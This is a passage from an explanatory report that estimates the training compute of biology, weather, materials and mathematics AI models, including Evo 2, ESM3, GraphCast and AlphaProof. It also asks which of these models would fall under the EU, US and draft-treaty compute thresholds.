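The longer of the two small runs used about 1/400 of the 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly attribute to the small version.

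Outsiders can't easily check the compute count for the large version of ESM3 against the hardware, because EvolutionaryScale described the hardware in its announcement only as "one of the highest throughput GPU clusters in the world today". The company believed that no one had used more compute to train a biological model. The published figures support this, since xTrimoPGLM-100B used a little over half as much.

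How much the extra compute helped depended on the task. In a test of predicting protein structures from single sequences, the large ESM3 scored 0.895 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold, an earlier model, scored 0.865. Scale made a clearer difference in protein design, where Hayes and colleagues found that larger versions of ESM3 could solve harder problems, particularly after further training on pairs of better and worse designs.

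The same team then built ESM Cambrian (ESMC), a family of three smaller models. They turn a protein sequence into lists of numbers that other programs can use to predict the protein's structure or properties. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, each of the three models processed 6.2 trillion tokens in training, more than three times as many as the large ESM3. For the largest ESMC model, the rule of 6 gives 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 2.37 × 10²³ that the developers report.

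Parameter count alone can be a poor guide to training compute. The 600-million-parameter ESMC used nearly as much as the medium ESM3, which has 13 times as many parameters. The developers trained the two smaller versions of ESMC beyond the point where a larger model would have made better use of the same compute. A small model takes less compute to run, which helps biologists who want to process millions of proteins.

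The work has since moved to Biohub, a non-profit biomedical research organisation, where Alex Rives, who led the work on ESM3, is now head of science. On 27 May, Biohub (2026) released the 6-billion-parameter ESMC for anyone to download. Its model card, Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf*, lists the same three compute figures as EvolutionaryScale, but a web page, Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, lists 1.26 × 10²² FLOP for all three sizes. This must be a copying error, because the models processed the same number of tokens and the largest has 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. Relying on that page would underestimate the largest model's compute by a factor of 19 and wrongly place it below a 10²³ FLOP threshold.

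Biohub released ESMFold2 on the same day. It combines the largest ESMC with a diffusion module that predicts the positions of atoms. *A world model of protein biology*, Biohub's guide to the code, describes its accuracy as equal to or better than AlphaFold 3's on a range of tests. Biohub also used it to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36% to 88% of the compact designs bound to their targets, as did 15% to 29% of the designs derived from antibodies.

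ESMFold2's developers trained its structure module on top of an existing model, so its training compute depends on whether that model's compute is included. Epoch AI includes such components in a model's total, as it explains in *Biology AI Models Documentation*. By that convention, ESMFold2 used at least 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six times the estimate for AlphaFold 3. In return, it can work without searching for related proteins, which makes its predictions about ten times faster.

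### Evo 2 and AlphaGenome

Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a stretch of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. Scientists at the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, developed it with the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities and released it in February 2025. The model can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, and it can write new DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes a later project in which researchers fine-tuned the model on viruses that infect bacteria and used it to design new ones. They tested 285 designs, of which 16 worked.

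Each token is one letter of DNA, or nucleotide. The full version has 40.3 billion parameters and processed 9.3 trillion nucleotides:

6 × 40.3 × 10⁹ parameters × 9.3 × 10¹² tokens ≈ 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developers, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, published the same figure in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. It is probably a little low because, as they note, it ignores the length of the training examples. Attention takes more arithmetic per token on longer examples, and the team increased the length in stages from 1,024 letters to 1 million. The effect should be limited, since 7.7 trillion of the 9.3 trillion tokens came in examples of 8,192 letters or fewer.

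Estimating from the hardware gives a higher figure. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), training took several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If "several months" means three, 2,000 chips could have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed. At the usual utilisation of 30% to 50%, they would have performed 4.6 to 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two to three and a half times the developers' figure.

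As with xTrimoPGLM-100B, the count is more reliable than the hardware estimate. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 chips would have needed only about 33 days. The rest of the time may have gone to smaller versions, failed starts and experiments, or the chips may have run well below 40%. A regulator without access to the count could easily overestimate the compute. If training took four months, an estimate at 50% utilisation would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the model used less than a quarter of that amount.

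The smaller versions of Evo 2 used much less. The 7B version has 6.5 billion parameters and trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, so the rule of 6 gives 9.4 × 10²² FLOP. This is just under 10²³, and counting the extra computation for longer examples might push it over.

The Arc Institute's description of Evo 2 as similar in scale to the most powerful language models was fair for the number of tokens but not for compute. By Brixi and colleagues' own figures, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, used 3.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16 times as much as Evo 2. The Chinese language model DeepSeek V3 was closer, at 3.28 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

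AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind announced in June 2025, needed far less compute than Evo 2. It takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurable properties, such as where a gene starts and how active it is in a given type of cell, but it doesn't write DNA. Google DeepMind said that training a single model took four hours and half the compute of Enformer, its earlier model for similar tasks. Enformer trained on 64 TPU v3 cores for about three days, which is about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so one AlphaGenome run comes to about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Google DeepMind then trained the released model on the predictions of several such models, so the whole project took more compute.

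### Compute outside the totals

A biology model's compute total can leave out much of the computation behind it, because many developers start from an existing model. Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 biology models and found that 253, about one in five, were fine-tuned from another model. Meta's ESM-2 family was the most common starting point, used for 58 models. If a university group fine-tuned the largest ESMC model for a day on one A100 chip at 40% utilisation, the group would perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Including the original training would make the total more than 20,000 times as large.

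Developers can also pass on a large model's abilities without copying its parameters. One group trained a compact model to imitate parts of Evo 2 while also training it on how DNA folds inside the cell. The Arc Institute reports that this cut the time and memory needed for later uses by a factor of 500. A count of the compute used to train the compact model would not include the 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Evo 2.

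Producing training data can also take computation. The ESM3 dataset included 236 million protein structures. Biologists have determined only a small fraction of known protein structures by experiment, so the developers added structures predicted by other models. The reported 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP matches the rule of 6 for the main training run alone, so it excludes the computation for those predictions and for the separate 700-million-parameter network that converts ESM3's output into atomic positions.

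Training compute excludes the compute used to run a model after training, and biologists can get better results by using more compute at that stage. Brixi and colleagues did this with Evo 2, without training it further, to design DNA in which chosen regions would be open to the cell's machinery and the others closed. They had Evo 2 propose many candidates for each piece of 128 letters, used Enformer and another model to predict which regions would be open, and kept the best candidates. With 30 or more candidates per piece, the designs scored around 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose steadily as the team multiplied the number of candidates. When collaborators put designed sequences into mouse stem cells, the measured pattern matched the intended one with scores of 0.92 to 0.95.

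### The rest of the field

The models in the table are famous or unusually large. Epoch AI's February 2026 survey of models released since September 2024 gives a better idea of the rest. Epoch AI collected about 34,000 papers, used language models to screen them and extract the details, and checked 72 notable models by hand. Most of the biology models in the survey have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters.

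The available compute figures range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. This range evidently leaves out general language models such as GPT-5.2, which the survey also includes. An A100 at 40% utilisation performs 10¹⁷ FLOP in about 13 minutes, though Epoch AI compares this amount to one day on a single chip. Epoch AI estimates that the largest biology training runs used about two orders of magnitude less compute than those of frontier models.

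A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs "in the high millions of dollars", according to Epoch AI, about ten times what Heim and Koessler's chip prices imply. The higher figure can be realistic, judging by Evo 2. Training it would have cost about $9 million if 2,000 H100 chips ran for three months at $2 per chip per hour, while Heim and Koessler's prices would give $1.6 million for the same number of FLOP. Their calculation assumes that chips are used efficiently, but research projects also pay for the time when they aren't.

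Compute estimates exist for only a small subset of the 1,196 models. An earlier Epoch AI dataset, which focused on the more important models, had estimates for 147 of 368 (40%) in June 2025. Biology models vary so much in design that estimating their compute takes more work than for language models. Epoch AI also gave compute less attention in the survey because it thinks the amount and quality of data limit biological AI more than compute does.

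Estimating compute involves some guesswork even in simple cases. DNABERT, a DNA model from 2021, trained for about 25 days on eight consumer graphics cards. Epoch AI estimated 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP from the hardware and 8.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by counting operations, so it recorded a value in between, 1.07 × 10²⁰. That is about 1/20,000 of Evo 2's compute, so an error of this size doesn't change whether DNABERT meets any threshold.

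The missing estimates are therefore less worrying for the many small academic models than for large, undisclosed company models. Epoch AI searched published papers for models, and most of those it found came from universities, but companies produced a much larger share of the 72 notable models. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has "limited insight" into models that biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies develop for their own use. These companies hold private data on molecules and experiments, and a large drug company could afford a training run on the scale of Evo 2's. The highest figures in the table are records only for published models, so a company may already have a larger one.

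## How much compute did weather, materials, physics and mathematics models use?

Most well-known models for weather, materials and physics used between a few times 10²⁰ and a few times 10²² FLOP. Among biology models, AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 fall in the same range, while ESM3 and Evo 2 used 10²⁴ FLOP or more. The clear exception outside biology is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind mathematics model whose training may also have taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

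Developers in these fields often publish the chips and the training time but not the FLOP, so the FLOP must be estimated with the hardware method. For weather models such as GraphCast, this method can give a figure several times too high, because the chips may do much less arithmetic per second than chips training language models.

### GraphCast

GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, forecasts the weather worldwide for the next ten days. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Each state consists of 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at different heights, at about a million points on a grid. The points are 0.25° apart, or 28 km at the equator. The training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts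 (ECMWF).

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, report that GraphCast beat ECMWF's best conventional single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Training took roughly four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, each with a peak speed of 275 trillion FLOP per second:

32 chips × 275 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 2.42 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²² FLOP

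That is the figure at peak speed. At 40% utilisation it falls to about 0.9 × 10²² FLOP.

The technical supplement to *GraphCast* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, describes the model in enough detail to count the operations instead. GraphCast is a graph network that transfers the weather data from the grid to a coarser mesh of 40,962 points, passes information along the mesh's links 16 times, and transfers the result back to the grid.

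1. In each of the 16 rounds, a small network with about 1.05 million weights processes every one of the mesh's 327,660 links, and another with about 0.79 million weights processes every mesh point. All 16 rounds take 6.0 × 10¹² multiplications.
2. The transfers between grid and mesh take another 8.6 × 10¹² multiplications, because they involve a million grid points and 4.7 million links.
3. With one addition for each multiplication, a six-hour forecast step takes 2.9 × 10¹³ FLOP. The backward pass triples this to 8.8 × 10¹³.
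4. Training began with 300,000 updates of the parameters, each using 32 examples of a single step. In a further 11,000 updates, the model had to forecast 2 to 12 steps in a row. The total is about 12.1 million steps.

8.8 × 10¹³ FLOP per step × 12.1 × 10⁶ steps ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

This count includes about 35.5 million weights, close to the 36.7 million parameters that Lam and colleagues report, so it probably leaves out little. As with xTrimoPGLM-100B, training involved recalculating some intermediate results, which may have raised the total to about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

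By the plain count, utilisation was about 5%, so the estimate that assumes 40% is eight times too high. Later measurements make such a low rate plausible. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, trained five weather models on Nvidia H100 chips and measured their speed. Microsoft's Aurora reached 368 trillion FLOP per second, or 37% of the peak they used for comparison, while GraphCast reached 10 trillion, or 1%. They explain that GraphCast is slow because passing information along the links of its graph depends mainly on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

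Loading the examples can also slow training. One GraphCast example contains at least three states of 236 million numbers each, or nearly 3 gigabytes in 32-bit format. When Campanella, Salon and colleagues adapted GraphCast to the ocean in *Lessons from Weather*, they found that feeding data to the model was the main bottleneck.

Epoch AI normally rates a hardware estimate as "confident", meaning within a factor of 3, if utilisation is the only guessed input. But GraphCast's hardware estimate, which assumes 40% utilisation, is more than 3 times the operation count. The other weather estimates that assume 40% are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

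### Other weather models

GenCast, Google DeepMind's next weather model, generates many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. According to *GenCast* (2023), training took a little over 3.5 days at low resolution and just under 1.5 days at full resolution, on 32 "TPUv5 instances". Google makes two chips of that generation, the v5e and the faster v5p. If each instance is one chip running at 40% utilisation, training took 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP on the v5e or 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP on the v5p.

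Developers keep the compute of weather models down by running most of their training updates at low resolution. GenCast first went through 2 million updates on a grid with points 1° apart, which has one-sixteenth as many points as the full-resolution grid. It then needed only 64,000 updates at full resolution, each of which took about 13 times as long.

Google DeepMind used more hardware for FGN, the model behind its WeatherNext 2 forecasts. FGN combines the forecasts of four separately trained networks. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that each network took 490 chip-days to train on a mixture of TPU v5p and v6e chips. The paper does not give the proportions, and the v6e has twice the peak speed of the v5p. At 40% utilisation, each network therefore took between 0.8 and 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, and all four took 3 to 6 × 10²².

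FGN used about 12 times as many chip-days as GenCast. It scored better than GenCast on 99.9% of the forecast targets, by an average of 6.5%, and predicted the paths of tropical cyclones about a day further ahead with the same accuracy. The extra compute doesn't explain all of the improvement, since a single smaller FGN network, about the size of GenCast, also beat GenCast on nearly every target. The project used more compute than the four final networks did, because the developers discarded one network that produced unstable forecasts and trained a replacement.

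The newest model in the series is WeatherNext 3, from August 2026. Google says it produces hourly forecasts starting from live satellite observations, at a resolution of about 10 km for surface weather on the grid and 5 km at weather stations. A 0.1° grid has about six times as many points as GraphCast's, so each step may well need more arithmetic. But total training compute also depends on the model's design and the number of training examples, so it can't be calculated from resolution alone.

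Two models from outside Google had similar training budgets:

- **Aurora**, from Microsoft, has 1.3 billion parameters and can also forecast air pollution and ocean waves. Its main training took about two and a half weeks on 32 A100 chips, which could perform 1.5 × 10²² FLOP at peak speed. With the 37% utilisation that Yu and colleagues measured on newer chips, the figure is 5.6 × 10²¹, not including later fine-tuning.
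- **AIFS**, ECMWF's own model, has 255 million parameters. Training took about a week on 64 A100 chips, or 1.2 × 10²² FLOP at peak speed. At 40% utilisation that would be 4.8 × 10²¹. Yu and colleagues measured only 34 trillion FLOP per second on an H100, about 3.4% of its ordinary 16-bit peak. At that rate, the total would be 4 × 10²⁰. ECMWF's engineers may have got more out of their chips, so the true figure could lie anywhere between the two.

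University groups have trained weather models with less compute. *LaDCast* (2025) compares several of them in H100 days, converting from other chips where necessary. Assuming 40% utilisation, ArchesWeatherGen's 10.3 H100 days come to about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Stormer's 64 to about 2.2 × 10²¹.

LaDCast took about 54 H100 days to train. Its first network, which compresses weather maps and has 256 million parameters, took 49 of those days, including fine-tuning. The forecasting network has 1.6 billion parameters, more than Aurora, but it works on the compressed maps and took only 5.3 days.

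### Materials, physics and Earth observation

Training compute is harder to estimate for models of materials and molecules. Google DeepMind's GNoME had proposed 2.2 million new crystals by 2023. Meta's UMA predicts the forces between atoms, which chemists would otherwise calculate with slow quantum-mechanical simulations. Both are graph networks, so their compute depends on the number of atoms and neighbours in each example.

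The medium version of Meta's UMA has 1.4 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for any one structure, and Meta trained it on about half a billion structures. If the average structure had 50 atoms and each atom counted as a token, the rule of 6 would give 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for one pass through the data. The real figure must be much higher, because the model also does calculations for every pair of neighbouring atoms, and training may have included several passes through the data. This estimate is too uncertain to include in a table, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100,000 for UMA to have reached 10²⁴ FLOP.

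MatterGen, Microsoft's model for designing materials with chosen properties, very probably used less than 10²² FLOP. Microsoft trained the base model on eight A100 chips, which would need 46 days to perform that many operations at peak speed and much longer when training a graph network.

In physics, Campanella and colleagues built the ocean version of GraphCast on an academic budget. They trained it for about 50,000 updates on eight nodes of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, which have 32 A100 chips in total. At 2 seconds per update, training took a little over a day, in which the chips could have performed at most about 10²¹ FLOP. The model's ocean forecasts were competitive with those of other AI models, but not yet with those of conventional simulations. Walrus, a broader physics model, was trained on simulations of many kinds of fluids and similar materials. It has 1.3 billion parameters,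 about as many as Aurora, but its training compute can't be estimated from the parameter count alone.

Earth observation models learn from satellite images. One of the largest from 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth Foundations, condenses images and other measurements into a short description of each 10-metre square of land. Training took 56 hours on 512 TPU v4 chips, 16 times as many as GraphCast used. That gives 2.8 × 10²² FLOP at peak speed and about 1.1 × 10²² at 40% utilisation.

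### AlphaProof

AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, it solved three of the six problems. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and their combined score would have earned a silver medal.

The core of AlphaProof is a network with 3 billion parameters, small by the standards of language models. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training. The network first learned to predict text from computer code and mathematics, then imitated proofs by human experts. Finally, it tried to prove or disprove millions of statements and learned from the attempts that Lean confirmed were successful.

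| Stage | Chip-days | FLOP at peak speed | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | Not needed for the count | – | 1.2 × 10²³ (counted) |
| Imitating human proofs | 10 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Main reinforcement learning | 80,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Extra training for one hard problem | up to 500 | 4.0 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²² |

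The conversions assume Google's TPU v6e, which has a peak speed of 918 trillion FLOP per second. Hubert and colleagues say they used this chip for the main reinforcement learning and the extra training, but they don't say they used it for the translation.

The first stage is another case where the size of the dataset is misleading. The dataset had about 300 billion tokens, but the network went through it roughly 50 times. The part that reads text processed 12 trillion tokens, and the part that writes it processed 3 trillion. From the layer sizes that Hubert and colleagues list in their supplement, the reading part has about 1.2 billion parameters and the writing part about 2 billion:

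6 × (1.2 × 10⁹ × 12 × 10¹² + 2 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This stage alone took about 100 times as much compute as GraphCast. The rule of 6 would give only 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for 3 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

Reinforcement learning used much more compute, almost all of it to search for proofs rather than to update the network. The main stage had about a million updates, each based on 4,096 pairs of an unfinished proof and a next step. Even if every unfinished proof were 1,024 tokens long and every next step 64, the updates would take only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, little more than 1% of the total at 40% utilisation. AlphaProof had a budget of at least 250 search steps per attempt, rising to as many as 16,000 if earlier attempts at the same statement had failed. Failed attempts also used compute, although the network learned nothing from them.

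AlphaProof's total depends on whether training includes the search that found the proofs or only the updates to the network. It makes sense to include the search, because the network could not have improved without it. If only the updates count, the reinforcement learning used no more compute than AlphaFold 3's training. With the search included, the main uncertainty is utilisation, because chips usually run further below their peak speed when they generate text than when they train on it. The main stage comes to 6 × 10²³ FLOP at 10% utilisation and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40%.

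AlphaProof's total also depends on whether it includes translating problems into Lean. Google DeepMind used a version of its general language model Gemini to turn about a million ordinary problems into 80 million formal statements. This step produced training data but did not train AlphaProof. Including it would more than double the total, even without the compute used to train Gemini.

AlphaProof could also keep training after it was given a problem. For a hard problem, Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants for AlphaProof to train on. This took an average of 500 chip-days per problem and raised AlphaProof's success rate on past Olympiad problems (excluding geometry) to 58%, from 44% with a 12-hour search on one chip. At peak speed, the chips could do nearly twice as much computation in 500 chip-days as GraphCast's chips could during its whole training run.

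AlphaProof is therefore an outlier among the models in this section, though not among all scientific models. Excluding the translation stage, it used about as much compute as ESM3 or Evo 2. Hubert and colleagues say that training on this scale is probably out of reach for most academic groups.

### Why most of these models are small

| Order of magnitude (FLOP) | Model | Best estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
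|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | ArchesWeatherGen | 4 × 10²⁰ | 40% utilisation |
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | AIFS | 4 × 10²⁰ to 5 × 10²¹ | 3.4% to 40% utilisation |
| 10²¹ or less | GraphCast for the ocean | below 10²¹ | Peak speed |
| 10²¹ | GraphCast | 1.1 × 10²¹ | Count of operations |
| 10²¹ | GenCast | 1.1 to 2.5 × 10²¹ | 40% utilisation, chip uncertain |
| 10²¹ | LaDCast | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 40% utilisation |
| 10²¹ | Stormer | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 40% utilisation |
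| 10²¹ | Aurora | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 37% utilisation |
| 10²¹ or less | MatterGen | probably below 10²² | Number of chips |
| 10²² | AlphaEarth Foundations | 1.1 × 10²² | 40% utilisation |
| 10²² | FGN (WeatherNext 2), four networks | 3 to 6 × 10²² | 40% utilisation, mixture of chips |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | AlphaProof, without translation | 0.8 to 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Count, plus 10% to 40% utilisation |
| No estimate | WeatherNext 3, GNoME, UMA, Walrus | – | Too little information |

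These models used little compute partly because they have few parameters. GraphCast has 36.7 million and Aurora 1.3 billion, while the biology models Evo 2 and the largest ESM3 have 40 billion and nearly 100 billion. Weather models use their parameters at a great many points on the globe, which raises their compute, so GraphCast still took about a third as much as AlphaFold 2.

The supply of weather data also limits training compute. GraphCast's training data cover 1979 to 2017 and contain about 57,000 atmospheric states, one for every six hours. Only about 1,460 new states become available each year. The 57,000 states contain some 13 trillion numbers, as many as there are tokens in a large language model's training data, but most of these numbers closely resemble their neighbours in space and time. GraphCast went through its data about 170 times during training, compared with about 2.3 times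 for ESM3 and its protein data. GraphCast's developers also tried adding data from 1959 to 1978, but saw little benefit and left them out.

Materials and physics models often learn from simulations, so their developers can produce more data, but each new calculation takes compute. AlphaProof needed less compute to produce new data because it could try to prove any statement written in Lean and train on every proof that passed Lean's check. Google DeepMind could therefore keep using compute to train a small network long after it had used up the human-written proofs.

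## Which scientific models would each threshold catch?

No publicly known model built for science has reached the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in European law or the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in American law. The 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty would have ruled out Evo 2 and the largest ESM3, which exceeded the cap by only 7%. Most well-known scientific models exceed 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval.

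In the table below, a plain number is the model's headroom, or how many times as much compute its developers could have used before reaching the threshold. For example, AlphaFold 3's headroom at 10²⁵ FLOP is 250. "Over 4×" means the model used four times the threshold.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40B | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | over 225× | over 23× | over 2.3× | 4.4 | 44 |
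| AlphaProof | 0.8 to 2.7 × 10²⁴ | over 80× to 270× | over 8× to 27× | 1.3 to over 2.7× | 3.7 to 12.5 | 37 to 125 |
| ESM3, large | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | over 107× | over 11× | over 1.07× | 9.3 | 93 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6.2 × 10²³ | over 62× | over 6.2× | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| ESMC, 6B | 2.37 × 10²³ | over 24× | over 2.4× | 4.2 | 42 | 420 |
| Evo 2, 7B | 9.4 × 10²² | over 9.4× | 1.06 | 11 | 106 | 1,060 |
| FGN, four networks | 3 to 6 × 10²² | over 3× to 6× | 1.7 to 3.3 | 17 to 33 | 170 to 330 | 1,700 to 3,300 |
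| AlphaFold 3 | 4 × 10²² | over 4× | 2.5 | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| ESM3, medium | 2.47 × 10²² | over 2.5× | 4 | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| AlphaEarth Foundations | 1.1 × 10²² | over 1.1× | 9 | 91 | 910 | 9,100 |
| Aurora | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 1.8 | 18 | 180 | 1,800 | 18,000 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | 3.3 | 33 | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| GraphCast | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 9 | 91 | 910 | 9,100 | 91,000 |
| AlphaGenome, single run | 2 × 10²⁰ | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

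### 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Errors in the estimates are unlikely to change which models a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would catch. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of about 31 in its least certain estimates, and even Evo 2 falls below the threshold by more than that. The margins are much smaller at 10²⁵ FLOP, where AlphaProof comes closest, falling below the threshold by a factor of 3.7 if its chips ran at 40% utilisation.

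Nearly all the models above these thresholds are general language models. Epoch AI found 33 models announced by about mid-2025 that were trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Thirty are general language models and three generate video. Epoch AI also looked for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with that much compute and found none. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than nine times as much as Evo 2 used two years later. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 220 times as much as Evo 2.

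Far fewer models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. On the list of 33, only Grok-3 and possibly Claude Opus 4 do. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

The true number may be towards the lower end. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that this figure includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. So the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold misses many leading general models as well as all the known scientific ones.

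A cap at either level could still affect scientists, because they also use general models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using general models, for work such as literature reviews, writing and coding, almost as much as specialised tools like AlphaFold.

### The 10²⁴ FLOP cap

The training compute of Evo 2, AlphaProof, ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM-100B is in each case within a factor of three of 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether a training run this close to a cap is legal can depend on how its compute is counted.

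ESM3 exceeds the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold by 7%, much less than the 30% error that the EU accepts in developers' estimates. EvolutionaryScale could have stayed below the threshold by stopping after 400,000 of its 430,000 training steps, at about 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Evo 2's developers would have needed a much larger change, such as stopping after 4.1 trillion of the 9.3 trillion nucleotides or training a model of about 18 billion parameters on all of them.

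xTrimoPGLM-100B was below the cap by its developers' count, but an inspector who relied on the hardware estimate would have judged the run illegal.

Whether the treaty would catch AlphaProof depends more on its definitions than on the exact compute figure. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning and self-play as part of a training run, so AlphaProof's search for proofs would probably count. They also define post-training as any run that follows a model's initial, general training, and cap it at 10²³ FLOP. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning used between 6 × 10²³ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To stay within the cap, its chips would have had to run at less than 1.6% of their peak speed. Scher and colleagues say they meant this lower cap for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, but their definition isn't limited to those models.

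The draft also has its own rule for counting operations, which takes the higher of the plain total and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. It gives no conversion rates. If one 32-bit operation counted as two, a model trained entirely in 32-bit arithmetic would reach the threshold with half as many operations.

Scher and colleagues set the cap slightly below the training compute of general models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. One of those models, DeepSeek V3, used less than one and a half times as much compute as Evo 2. Many compute estimates have errors larger than that difference, so a cap at this scale can't reliably rule out chatbots like DeepSeek V3 while permitting DNA models like Evo 2. Permitting the DNA models would require an exemption.

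### 10²³ and 10²² FLOP

In early 2024, xTrimoPGLM-100B was the only model clearly above the 10²³ FLOP threshold for biological sequence models in President Biden's executive order, since revoked. Three more have since passed it: the large ESM3, the 6-billion-parameter ESMC and the 40B version of Evo 2. The 7B version of Evo 2 is just below it. The EU's threshold is also 10²³ FLOP, but the four models above it appear to fall outside the Commission's criterion because they don't generate human language.

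Ten of the 14 models in the table exceed 10²² FLOP. Under the draft treaty, the developers of AlphaFold 3 would have needed approval, while those of AlphaFold 2 would not. A single AlphaFold 2 network would have stayed below the threshold even if its chips had run at peak speed, but the five networks in the released system might exceed it together. Each of the four networks in FGN, a weather model, took 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, so whether FGN's developers would have needed approval could also depend on whether an inspector counted them as one training run or four.

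The hardware method puts GraphCast's training compute at about 0.9 × 10²² FLOP if utilisation is 40% and 1.1 × 10²² if it is 50%, so the assumed utilisation determines whether the model exceeds the 10²² threshold. Counting operations gives a far lower figure. A developer could use that figure to argue that the model didn't need approval, but an inspector using the hardware method might disagree.

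For a run to be approved under Scher and colleagues' version of the treaty, American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the training site and agree in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. Developers may also use only techniques on an approved list. The list could be a serious obstacle for scientific models, because many have unusual designs. Evo 2, for example, combines attention with convolution, an operation that applies the same small filter all along a sequence. The Arc Institute thinks this improved design is probably why Evo 2 did better than Evo 1 at designing viruses that infect bacteria. Under the treaty, the 7B version of Evo 2 would have had headroom of 11 below the cap, but its developers could not have trained it until the agency had put its design on the list.

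### Many models spared, but fewer of the largest

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would affect almost no scientific models. Most of the biology models in Epoch AI's survey have a few billion parameters at most. By the rule of 6, a model with 3 billion parameters would need to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, six times as many as Evo 2 did. The rule can greatly underestimate compute for designs like AlphaFold's, but most of the models come from universities, and few university groups could afford a training run that costs millions of dollars.

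The few models above the cap include the largest published models of proteins and DNA. They also include AlphaProof, a leading mathematics model, if the higher estimate of its training compute is right. A cap could therefore allow more than 99% of scientific models and still rule out some of the most capable ones.

Scientists do not always build on the largest models. In Epoch AI's survey, they most often fine-tuned models from the ESM-2 family, followed by ProtBERT (15 models), and AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2 (seven each). The 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so Meta could have trained it without approval even under the draft treaty.

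Evo 2 is above the cap and has been widely useful. The Arc Institute counts more than 100,000 downloads of the model's versions from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers have used Evo 2 to assess variants of APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and to classify mutations in farm animals. If a cap had prevented its training, many researchers outside the laboratories that developed it would also have lost a useful tool.

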